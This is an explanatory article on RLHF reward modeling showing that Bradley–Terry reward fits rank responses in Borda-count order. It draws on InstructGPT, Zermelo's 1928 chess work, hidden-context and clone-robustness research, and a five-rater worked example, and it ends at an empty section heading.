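# Borda Counts of Human Rankings as a Reward Signal for Training AI

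## Rankings, Borda points and reward models

The Borda count is a voting rule for ranked ballots. A candidate earns one point for each candidate ranked below it on a ballot, and the candidate with the most points across all ballots wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 1770, although Nicholas of Cusa had thought of it in 1435.

Developers of AI language models have a similar problem. They show people several of a model's responses to one prompt and ask which are better. The people disagree, but the training that follows needs a single score for each response. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score for it, and shifts toward outputs that score higher.

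*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. First, people rank possible outputs. Second, if more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines their judgments by some rule, such as a majority vote. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, which can score any output, including outputs nobody has ranked. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The people who rank outputs are *raters* (also called annotators or labelers), and the Borda count is one possible rule for combining their judgments. A developer can also skip the second step and fit the reward model to every rater's judgments, in which case the fitting determines how disagreements are resolved.

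### Five raters and three responses

Suppose five raters rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Two raters rank them A, C, B from best to worst, and the other three rank them B, A, C. With three responses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| Ranking | Raters | Points to A | Points to B | Points to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
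| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

A wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five raters put B first. B therefore beats both A and C by three votes to two when the responses are compared in pairs. A response that a majority of raters prefers to each other response in such comparisons is called a *Condorcet winner*, after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. B is the Condorcet winner here.

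Both results are tallied correctly, but only the Borda count reflects how low the dissenters rank a response. B's supporters all put A second, while A's supporters put B last, behind C, which nobody put first. C affects the Borda result even though it has no chance of winning. Removing it from every ballot would put B ahead of A by 3 points to 2.

The Borda totals also count pairwise wins. Each ranking of three responses contains three pairs, so the five raters have made fifteen pairwise judgments. A wins seven of these (two against B, five against C), B wins six and C wins two. These match the Borda totals because a response earns one point for each response ranked below it. Each response takes part in ten judgments, and dividing its wins by ten gives its *Borda score*: 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. This is the chance that a rater picked at random prefers the response to an alternative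 picked at random. Rules that give fixed points to each rank and add them up are called *positional rules*. The Borda count is the positional rule in which points fall by the same amount from each rank to the next.

### How raters ranked responses for InstructGPT

The historical case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses, graded each response from 1 to 7, then ranked them all from best to worst. The researchers showed many responses at once to collect comparisons faster. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts.

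The team then split every ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. In a ranking of four, the top response wins three pairs, the next wins two, the next one and the last none. Nobody at OpenAI was counting Borda points, but the points were there in the training data, as the number of times each response appeared on the winning side. (The instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped the tied pairs before training.)

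When Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. It adapted too closely to the responses it had seen, because the same response could drive as many as eight separate updates. So they kept the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item and divided that item's loss by the number of pairs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) points out that without this division, prompts with more responses would carry more weight because they produce more pairs. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

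Long rankings are no longer the typical format. According to Lambert, raters now most often use a scale to mark which of two responses is better and by how much, for instance from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Developers then usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. Many new projects collect no new human judgments and take comparisons from another AI model instead. The mix of human and AI judgments behind the leading models is not public. Developers still use InstructGPT's unit of data, a pair of responses with one marked as preferred, and its method of turning such pairs into a score.

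### From pairs to a reward

A *reward model* is trained on human judgments to give each response a number, called the reward. The AI is then trained to produce responses with higher rewards. Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs the reward.

To learn rewards from choices, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If responses *i* and *j* have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that a rater prefers *i* is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference:

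$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards in this way so that the responses written by their contractors averaged zero. Similarly, giving every rank one extra point doesn't change the order produced by the Borda count, provided every rater ranks every response.

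Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing the *Bradley–Terry loss*, also called the logistic loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss on that pair is 0.69. If it puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the rejected response ahead by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Because a large lead for the wrong response raises the loss far more than the same lead for the right one lowers it, the rewards stay moderate when raters disagree. For example, three of the five raters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. On those five judgments alone, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of B winning is 60%, which puts B's reward 0.41 above A's.

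Once C is included, no three rewards can reproduce all three results. All five raters prefer A to C, so A's reward must be far above C's. If B's reward is above A's, then B should beat C almost every time, but it does so only three times in five. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise. When every pair counts equally, a general theorem guarantees that they put the three responses in their Borda order, with A on top.

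A developer can also train on whole rankings without splitting them into pairs. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. For example, a rater who gives the order A, C, B chooses A from all three, then C over B. With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert, the Starling models, an early open family, used a loss of this kind.

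InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and tested how well reward models fitted to pairs of responses predicted their choices. The models were right 72.4% of the time for the raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. Because raters differ this often, a single score per response can hardly predict their choices much more accurately.

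### Training against the reward

Once the reward model exists, the language model trains against it. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those the raters saw, so without safeguards the language model will drift toward text that scores well but that no rater would like.

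The remedy is a *KL penalty*, a term in training that keeps the new model close to the model it started from. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the quantity that training tries to raise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the new model gives the response, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the new model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; hence the initials. The number β sets the price of moving. InstructGPT used 0.02, so a response that had become ten times as likely as before paid a penalty of about 0.05.

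Because of this penalty, the size of a reward matters as well as its rank. Suppose someone used the Borda results as rewards for A, B and C. The totals 7, 6 and 2 and the scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 put them in the same order, but A leads B by 1 in the totals and by 0.1 in the scores. At a fixed β, the larger lead shifts the model much further toward A.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

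### How often several raters judge the same responses

The five-rater example assumes that several people rank the same set of responses, which is uncommon in practice. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of cost. Raters who disagreed had therefore mostly judged different responses, and the reward model combined their preferences across prompts without anyone counting votes on a particular response. Single labels still seem to be the norm. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four judgments for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward modeling, kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

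Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for public datasets on which to compare groups of raters and found that data with several raters per item and each rater's answer preserved "are scarce". PRISM, a large collection of conversations, has one participant per conversation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that many open datasets have a varied group of raters, but each rater judges different responses. Other datasets have several raters per item but publish only the combined result. HelpSteer2, from the chip company Nvidia, at first gave only the mean of five raters' scores, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual scores. HelpSteer2's successor had three to five raters per comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that the dataset's makers kept the three judgments closest to one another,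 averaged them, and threw out comparisons on which even those three were far apart. This filtering removes the cases in which the choice of combining rule would matter most.

Such cases are common when nobody filters them out. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two subject experts judge each comparison, and Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. But even MultiPref compares only two responses at a time, which makes the Borda count a count of votes that cannot differ from the majority.

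The clearest recent example of several people fully ranking the same responses is the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), 982 people ranked three responses per prompt across 140 prompts. *CoVal* combined their rankings into one by averaging each response's position.

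That is equivalent to the Borda count, at least for full rankings without ties, because each step down in position lowers the score by one point. In the five-rater example, the average positions are 1.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.6 for C, so A again ranks first. Hitzig and colleagues used the crowd's order to evaluate scores they had derived from written criteria, and the two agreed on about three in four pairs. They did not train a model on the crowd's order.

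### Two separate questions

A developer could try to replace the fitted reward with Borda points by collecting rankings, counting points and training on the totals. This would require several raters per set of responses, which few projects have, and a choice of scale for the points, because of the KL penalty. Points also exist only for responses that somebody has ranked, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. InstructGPT's final stage ran through 256,000 responses, and no rater had scored any of them. The developer must therefore either use a model to predict points for new responses or train only on responses that raters have already ranked.

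Another question is whether the mathematics of the Bradley–Terry loss already makes the fitted reward amount to Borda points. If so, a developer who fits a reward model to the five raters' fifteen judgments has in effect scored the responses by Borda count, and has trained the model to prefer A over the response that most of the raters put first. The same would apply to the reward models that developers have been training for years, whether or not they have heard of Borda.

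A fitted reward may put responses in exactly the Borda order even if the raw Borda points are a poor training signal because they are equally spaced and their scale is arbitrary.

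## Why training on pairs already ranks responses by Borda points

Suppose raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and a developer gives each response whatever reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. One response then has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score:

$$r_i > r_j \iff \text{Borda}(i) > \text{Borda}(j)$$

The result is nearly a century old, and its proof uses one derivative and one fact about increasing functions. The proof below follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats AI training as a form of voting.

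### Predicted wins match actual wins

At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any reward can lower the loss, so its slope with respect to each reward is zero. The proof begins by calculating that slope.

Suppose response *i* wins a comparison with response *j*. The loss on that pair is −log σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), and raising *r*ᵢ slightly changes it at the rate σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) − 1. The rate is negative because a higher reward for the winner lowers the loss. If *i* loses instead, the loss is −log σ(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ) and the rate is σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), which is positive. One formula covers both cases:

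$$\text{slope} = (\text{predicted chance that } i \text{ wins}) - (1 \text{ if } i \text{ won, } 0 \text{ if it lost})$$

For example, if the model gives *i* a 58% chance of winning, the slope is −0.42 after a win and +0.58 after a loss, so an unexpected result moves the reward more than an expected one.

Now add up the slopes over every comparison that involves *i*. If *i* met *j* in $n_{ij}$ comparisons and won $w_i$ comparisons in all, the total slope is zero when

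$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = w_i$$

The left side is the expected number of wins for *i* under the fitted model, and the right side is the number of comparisons *i* did win. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) calls this the "retrodictive criterion", meaning that the two numbers match for every competitor in the comparisons used to fit the model. The loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a point where every slope is zero is a minimum.

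With *m* responses and *n* comparisons per pair, each response takes part in *n*(*m* − 1) comparisons. Dividing both sides by that number gives the predicted average win rate on the left and the Borda score on the right, so the two are equal for every response.

### A higher win rate requires a higher reward

The remaining step is to show that the response with the higher predicted win rate also has the higher reward. This needs proof because any two responses face slightly different opponents. In the five-rater example, A faces B and C, while B faces A and C.

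Halpern and colleagues get around this by letting every response also meet itself and counting that as half a win. This adds the same half to everyone's total, so it can't change the order. All the responses now face the same field, and a single function gives the predicted win rate of a response with reward *t*:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sigma(t - r_k)$$

Each term in the sum rises as *t* rises, so *f* rises too. If *i* has a higher win rate than *j*, then *f*(*r*ᵢ) is greater than *f*(*r*ⱼ), so *r*ᵢ must be greater than *r*ⱼ. Conversely, a higher reward implies a higher win rate, and responses with equal Borda scores get equal rewards.

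The function has to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a variant that learns the function from the data and allows it to be flat in places, so two responses with different rewards can have an even chance against each other. For that variant, the paper recommends ranking responses by the Borda count of the predicted chances instead of by their rewards. Ordinary reward modeling doesn't have this problem because it uses the logistic function, which has no flat stretches.

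Neither step requires raters to choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, because the observed win rates are counted from the rankings and can follow any pattern. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce. But each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, and the Borda count also gives a three-way tie. If the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, the model's predictions about particular pairs can be wrong, but the rewards still put the responses in Borda order. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, is therefore too pessimistic when it lists a wrong Bradley–Terry assumption among the reasons the link to Borda may fail.

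### The five raters' rewards

The five raters made fifteen pairwise judgments, of which A won seven, B six and C two. Each pair came up five times, so dividing the wins by five gives the equations that the rewards must satisfy:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 1.4$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = 1.2$$
$$\sigma(r_C - r_A) + \sigma(r_C - r_B) = 0.4$$

The solution puts A 0.31 above B, and B 1.24 above C. If the three rewards average zero, they are 0.62, 0.31 and −0.93.

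| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by the same 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each response. The model overrates A against B and underrates it against C, so A's predicted average is still 70%, its Borda score. The predicted averages for B and C are also correct, at 60% and 20%. However, the model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer A to B.

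One can do this fit by hand with a method that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. It works with strengths, where the strength $s_i$ of a response is *e* raised to the power of its reward. The equation for expected wins becomes a rule for updating each strength from the current ones:

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}$$

If all three strengths start at 1, the denominator is 5 for every response, so the first round gives 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4. These are in the ratio 7 : 6 : 2, the same as the Borda counts. Later rounds change the ratio to about 9.4 : 6.9 : 2 but keep the order. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), the method reaches the best fit from any positive starting values if a unique best fit exists.

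The equations contain only the number of wins and the number of times each pair met, not which response beat which. Suppose that in a different group of five raters, two rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. A again wins seven comparisons, B six and C two, so the fitted rewards are identical to the first group's. Yet in this group three of the five raters prefer A to B, and A is the Condorcet winner. A developer who saw only the rewards could not tell which group had done the rating.

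Statisticians call the win totals a *sufficient statistic* for the strengths, meaning that nothing else in the data affects the fit. With totals of seven, six and two, the share of raters who prefer A to B could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Hamilton and colleagues review a result showing that, among all the sets of win chances that match the totals, the Bradley–Terry model gives the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model's 58% for A over B is thus the least committal guess for someone who knows only the totals. The first group lies at the edge of the possible range, which is why the model fits it so badly. The model fits the second group to within 3 percentage points on every pair.

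### From chess tournaments to raters who disagree

Zermelo wanted to rate chess players even when they had not all met equally often. Tournaments of his day had every player meet every other the same number of times, usually twice, and ranked them by games won, as his paper explains (in English, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001)). He gave each player a strength, assumed what people now call the Bradley–Terry model, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Glickman, a statistician, sets out the argument in *Introductory note to 1928*. Zermelo proved that in a balanced tournament the fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their total scores, so his method would not have changed the final standings of an ordinary tournament. He tried it on the New York tournament of 1924.

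Few statisticians noticed Zermelo's paper at first. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently developed the same model and nearly the same algorithm in 1952, and the model took their name. Lester Ford proved the result about total scores again in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo or of Bradley and Terry. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser with bringing Zermelo's paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s.

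According to Glickman, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that Zermelo's model, which uses the logistic curve, is the only one of its kind whose fitted order always matches the order of total scores. The proof covers models in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. The derivative above shows why the choice of curve matters. With the logistic curve, each comparison contributes its prediction minus its outcome, and all comparisons count equally. With a different curve, each contribution also has a weight that depends on how lopsided the model expects the comparison to be. The fit then balances weighted wins, so its order can differ from the order of total scores. The main alternative, Louis Thurstone's model from the 1920s, uses the bell curve. Its fits are usually very similar in practice, according to Hamilton and colleagues, so a developer who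 switched to it would mostly still get the Borda order, but without a guarantee.

*Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) examines the connection to voting, which none of the authors above had in mind. Halpern and colleagues take the modern form of the theorem from that paper. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extended the connection to AI training.

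Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The simplest example is the rater's identity. Each rater has consistent preferences, but the training data pool everyone's answers and therefore show only what share of people prefer one response to another. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the responses by Borda count.

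The algebra is close to Zermelo's, but the interpretation is different. According to Halpern and colleagues, the older work assumes that each competitor has a true strength and that upsets are chance deviations from it. If that is right, the fit recovers the true order, and it doesn't matter which voting rule it resembles. Siththaranjan and colleagues drop the assumption. When 40% of raters prefer A to B because raters want different things from an AI, there is no true strength to recover. The order then depends on how people's preferences are weighed against one another, which the training loss determines by default.

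Known weaknesses of the Borda count therefore carry over to reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of B's three supporters moved A from second place to last, A would drop from 7 points to 5, B would keep its 6 and C would rise to 4. The fitted rewards would then rank B first. To do this deliberately, the raters would need some idea of how the others were voting. A contractor judging responses alone rarely has that information, but an organized group rating a public chatbot might.

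### An experiment with known utilities

To check the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which they knew each alternative's utility, or how much it was worth, in each hidden context. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context is a coin flip that affects how the person comparing them values them. An alternative *a* below 0.8 is worth *a* to everybody. An alternative of 0.8 or more is worth either 2*a* or 0, depending on the coin flip.

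Every alternative *a* has expected utility *a*, including those above 0.8, which are worth 2*a* half the time and zero otherwise. The best alternative is therefore 1. The Borda score rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as *a* approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45, because alternatives above 0.8 are worth nothing half the time, when they lose to nearly everything. It recovers only to 0.55 at *a* = 1. So the alternative with the highest expected utility has the same Borda score as the alternative 0.45, which is worth less than half as much on average.

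When the researchers fitted a utility function to comparisons in the usual way, the learned utilities closely followed the Borda score and differed from expected utility. A model trained to maximize them would have chosen an alternative just under 0.8.

The drop follows from another result in the same paper, that an alternative's Borda score equals its percentile among all the alternatives in each hidden context, averaged over the contexts. The alternative 1 ranks at the top when the coin flip is favorable and close to the bottom when it isn't, so its average is near the middle. In the favorable case it is worth 2, about two and a half times as much as the best alternatives below 0.8, but a larger gain wouldn't raise its average because it already ranks at the top.

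This is good evidence that ordinary training finds the minimum that the theorem describes, at least in a problem with one dimension and plentiful data. The paper's experiment with a language model is less direct evidence. It uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick an AI into misbehaving, with one safe response and one harmful response in each pair. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained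 on both in 25.1%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the 25.1% as a result of Borda aggregation. The figure is consistent with that, but almost any way of blending the two standards would give a figure somewhere in between. A sharper test would compute Borda scores for a set of real responses and compare them with the rewards, which the experiment did not do.

### What the theorem requires

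Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem for unlimited data. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a study of leaderboards on which the public votes between AI models, proves it for any finite set of votes in which every pair gets the same number of votes. Complete rankings always meet this condition, because a rater who ranks all the responses judges each pair exactly once. The fifteen judgments in the example meet it, so the rewards put the responses in exactly the same order as the Borda count. Unlimited data matters for the further claim that the rewards match the Borda order of the whole population from which the raters come. A lead of 7 points to 6 among five people is weak evidence of that population's order.

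A best fit must also exist. If one response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Ford's condition rules this out by requiring that, however the responses are split into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten a member of the other. The five raters' rankings meet this condition only because two raters put B last. If those two had ranked C last instead, C would have had no wins, and its reward would have fallen without limit. A single rater who ranks everything without ties always violates the condition, and most of InstructGPT's prompts had a single rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the rewards finite by adding a small penalty on their squares. This preserves the order because the penalty's contribution to the slope also rises with the reward.

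The theorem assumes that each response can take any reward, independently of the others. In real reward models, a neural network computes every reward from the text, so changing the reward of one response also shifts the rewards of similar responses. This lets the model score responses nobody has rated, but the theorem guarantees nothing about those scores. A large network may come close to meeting the assumption on the responses it was trained on, but how close has to be measured by experiment.

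Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem determines only the order of the rewards, not their spacing. DPO minimizes the same loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward, so the probability of the response with the highest Borda score grows by the largest factor. That response may not become the most likely one, because it may have started out very unlikely. *Aggregation* describes the factor as proportional to the Borda score, which the proof does not support. Halpern and colleagues claim only that the factors and the scores are in the same order.

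Finally, the theorem depends on how the developer processes the votes before training and on which pairs the raters compare. If the developer first reduces the votes on each pair to a single majority label, Halpern and colleagues note, the fit follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues allow some responses to appear more often than others, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. The Borda score is then the chance of beating an alternative drawn from that distribution, so a response's rank depends on which alternatives are common.

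## How the choice of comparisons changes the result

In the five-rater example, every pair came up equally often, which is rare in real datasets. The *comparison distribution* is how often each response is drawn for comparison, as a share of all draws. Changing it can put a different response on top even if no rater changes their mind.

### The share at which B overtakes A

Suppose a developer builds a dataset by drawing two responses at a time, independently, from a distribution in which A, B and C have shares $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$. Sometimes both draws give the same response, and this counts as a tie, worth half a win. Of the five raters, three prefer B to A, all five prefer A to C, and three prefer B to C. The Borda scores of A and B are therefore

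$$\text{Borda}(A) = 0.5\,d_A + 0.4\,d_B + 1.0\,d_C$$
$$\text{Borda}(B) = 0.6\,d_A + 0.5\,d_B + 0.6\,d_C$$

Because the shares add up to 1, the difference depends only on C's share:

$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.4\,d_C - 0.1\,(d_A + d_B) = 0.5\,d_C - 0.1$$

B gains slightly on A whenever the opponent is A or B, but A gains four times as much on B whenever the opponent is C. A therefore outranks B only if C makes up more than 20% of the comparison distribution. With equal shares, C makes up a third and A leads, but if C's share falls to 10%, B leads. C comes last whatever the shares are.

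Nobody asks a rater to compare a response with itself, and such comparisons would not affect the fit, because their loss is 0.69 whatever the rewards are. But leaving them out of the Borda score can give the wrong order. For example, if A makes up 70% of the draws, B 10% and C 20%, A can win 80% of its comparisons with other responses and B only 60%, even though the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal rewards. The fit accounts for their different opponents, since A mostly faces C and B mostly faces A. If self-comparisons are included as ties, A and B both score 0.59.

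The link between rewards and Borda scores may not hold if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. For example, suppose five raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. B wins 60% of its comparisons with each, so the best fit puts B's reward 0.41 above the other two. A and C have equal rewards, although all five raters prefer A to C.

When the leading responses are close, a much smaller change in the shares is enough to change which one ranks highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. If each type chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the first response beats the second 49.8% of the time. The top position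 then depends on whether the third response makes up more than about 3.7% of the draws. Raising its share from 2% to 4% moves the top position from the second response to the first, even with unlimited comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar flip using survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the responses, the researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the five answer options, then computed Borda scores. When every option was equally likely to appear in a comparison, "not too likely" came first. Moving a fifth of the probability to other options put a different one on top. Nobody ranked the options, so the preferences come from a model of the answers. The researchers also selected this question, though they report similar results in other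 Pew surveys. The example shows that realistic disagreement can produce a flip, but not how often it does.

In AI training, the responses that raters compare usually come from the model itself, so the distribution of comparisons depends on what the model tends to write and changes over time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a point by the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that voting has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the model changes as developers collect data.

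In the five-rater example, suppose a model gives A, B and C equally often and then trains on the fitted rewards of 0.62, 0.31 and −0.93, with the KL penalty's β set to 1. If training reaches its optimum, the new model gives A 51% of the time, B 38% and C 11%. If the same raters then compare responses from the new model, C's share is below the 20% threshold, so B gets the highest reward. B would keep the highest reward in later rounds, because C always has the lowest reward and so keeps losing share.

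### Near-duplicate responses

A response's share can also change because the dataset contains several versions of it. The table shows how adding copies affects the five-rater example when every response is drawn equally often and raters are indifferent between a response and its copy.

| Responses compared | C's share | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.57 | A |
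| Two extra copies of A | 1/5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | tie |
| Three extra copies of A | 1/6 | 0.57 | 0.58 | B |
| Three extra copies of B | 1/6 | 0.52 | 0.53 | B |
| Three extra copies of C | 2/3 | 0.82 | 0.58 | A |

Adding copies of A hurts A, because B beats each copy 60% of the time while A only ties with it. Adding copies of C, which is never in contention, helps A. Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding copies of a candidate cannot change the outcome in this way, and the Borda count has long been known to fail this test.

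Copies are a much more common problem in language models than in elections. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, worded in different ways. Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch, and their number depends largely on how the responses were sampled and filtered.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates. In their example, three responses *a*, *b* and *c* have Borda scores of 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. Adding a copy of *c* puts *b* ahead of *a* by 2.14 to 2.04, because *b* beats *c* 64% of the time and *a* beats *c* only 45% of the time. They propose that adding a near-duplicate should barely change the existing rewards, and that the duplicate should get almost the same reward as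 the original.

Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. It starts from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. The weight $w_i$ of response *i* is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to *i* than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two weights:

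$$\text{weighted loss} = -\sum_{i \neq j} w_i\, w_j\, p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer *i* to *j*. The full version also includes a small weighted penalty on large rewards. The paper illustrates the weights with three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, almost all of it on the new response, while the weights of the first two drop only to 0.34 and 0.24.

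Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit orders responses by a weighted Borda score, in which the weights replace the shares $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$. In effect, the developer chooses the comparison distribution instead of using the one the sampling produced. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, tightly packed copies of A split A's third, and A still ranks first. But if C occupies only 15% of the space, the weighted fit ranks B first with or without copies.

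The result therefore depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues list three choices that fix the weights: the embedding, the distance measure, and the region of space that counts as possible responses. The proof also assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually between nearby points. An embedding may violate this assumption by placing two medical answers that differ only in a dose close together, though a rater who knows the right dose would judge them very differently.

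A developer may also have reason to leave the shares unchanged. If the alternatives come from the current model, the ordinary Borda score is the chance that a rater prefers a response to what the model would otherwise have written, which may be what a developer trying to improve on that model cares about. The weighted score compares a response with alternatives spread evenly over the embedding space, a distribution no user ever sees. Its advantage is that rewards are more stable, because they no longer depend on how many paraphrases are in the dataset.

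To test the remedy, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of rater. In this population, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-duplicates of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

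If the simulated raters followed their instructions, the Borda scores in the original dataset are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. When food and restaurants make up half the descriptions, romance drops to 0.50 and art rises to 0.55, because 70% of raters prefer art to food. As these scores predict, the standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest on the data with restaurants. The weighted model's average rewards stayed about the same, and a second choice of the region of possible responses gave similar results.

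The experiment is a useful check because it used neural networks and real text, and each response appeared in only one comparison. But the researchers designed the raters so that near-duplicates would matter. They say that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories, and that the experiment cannot show how common the problem is.

### One function for all responses

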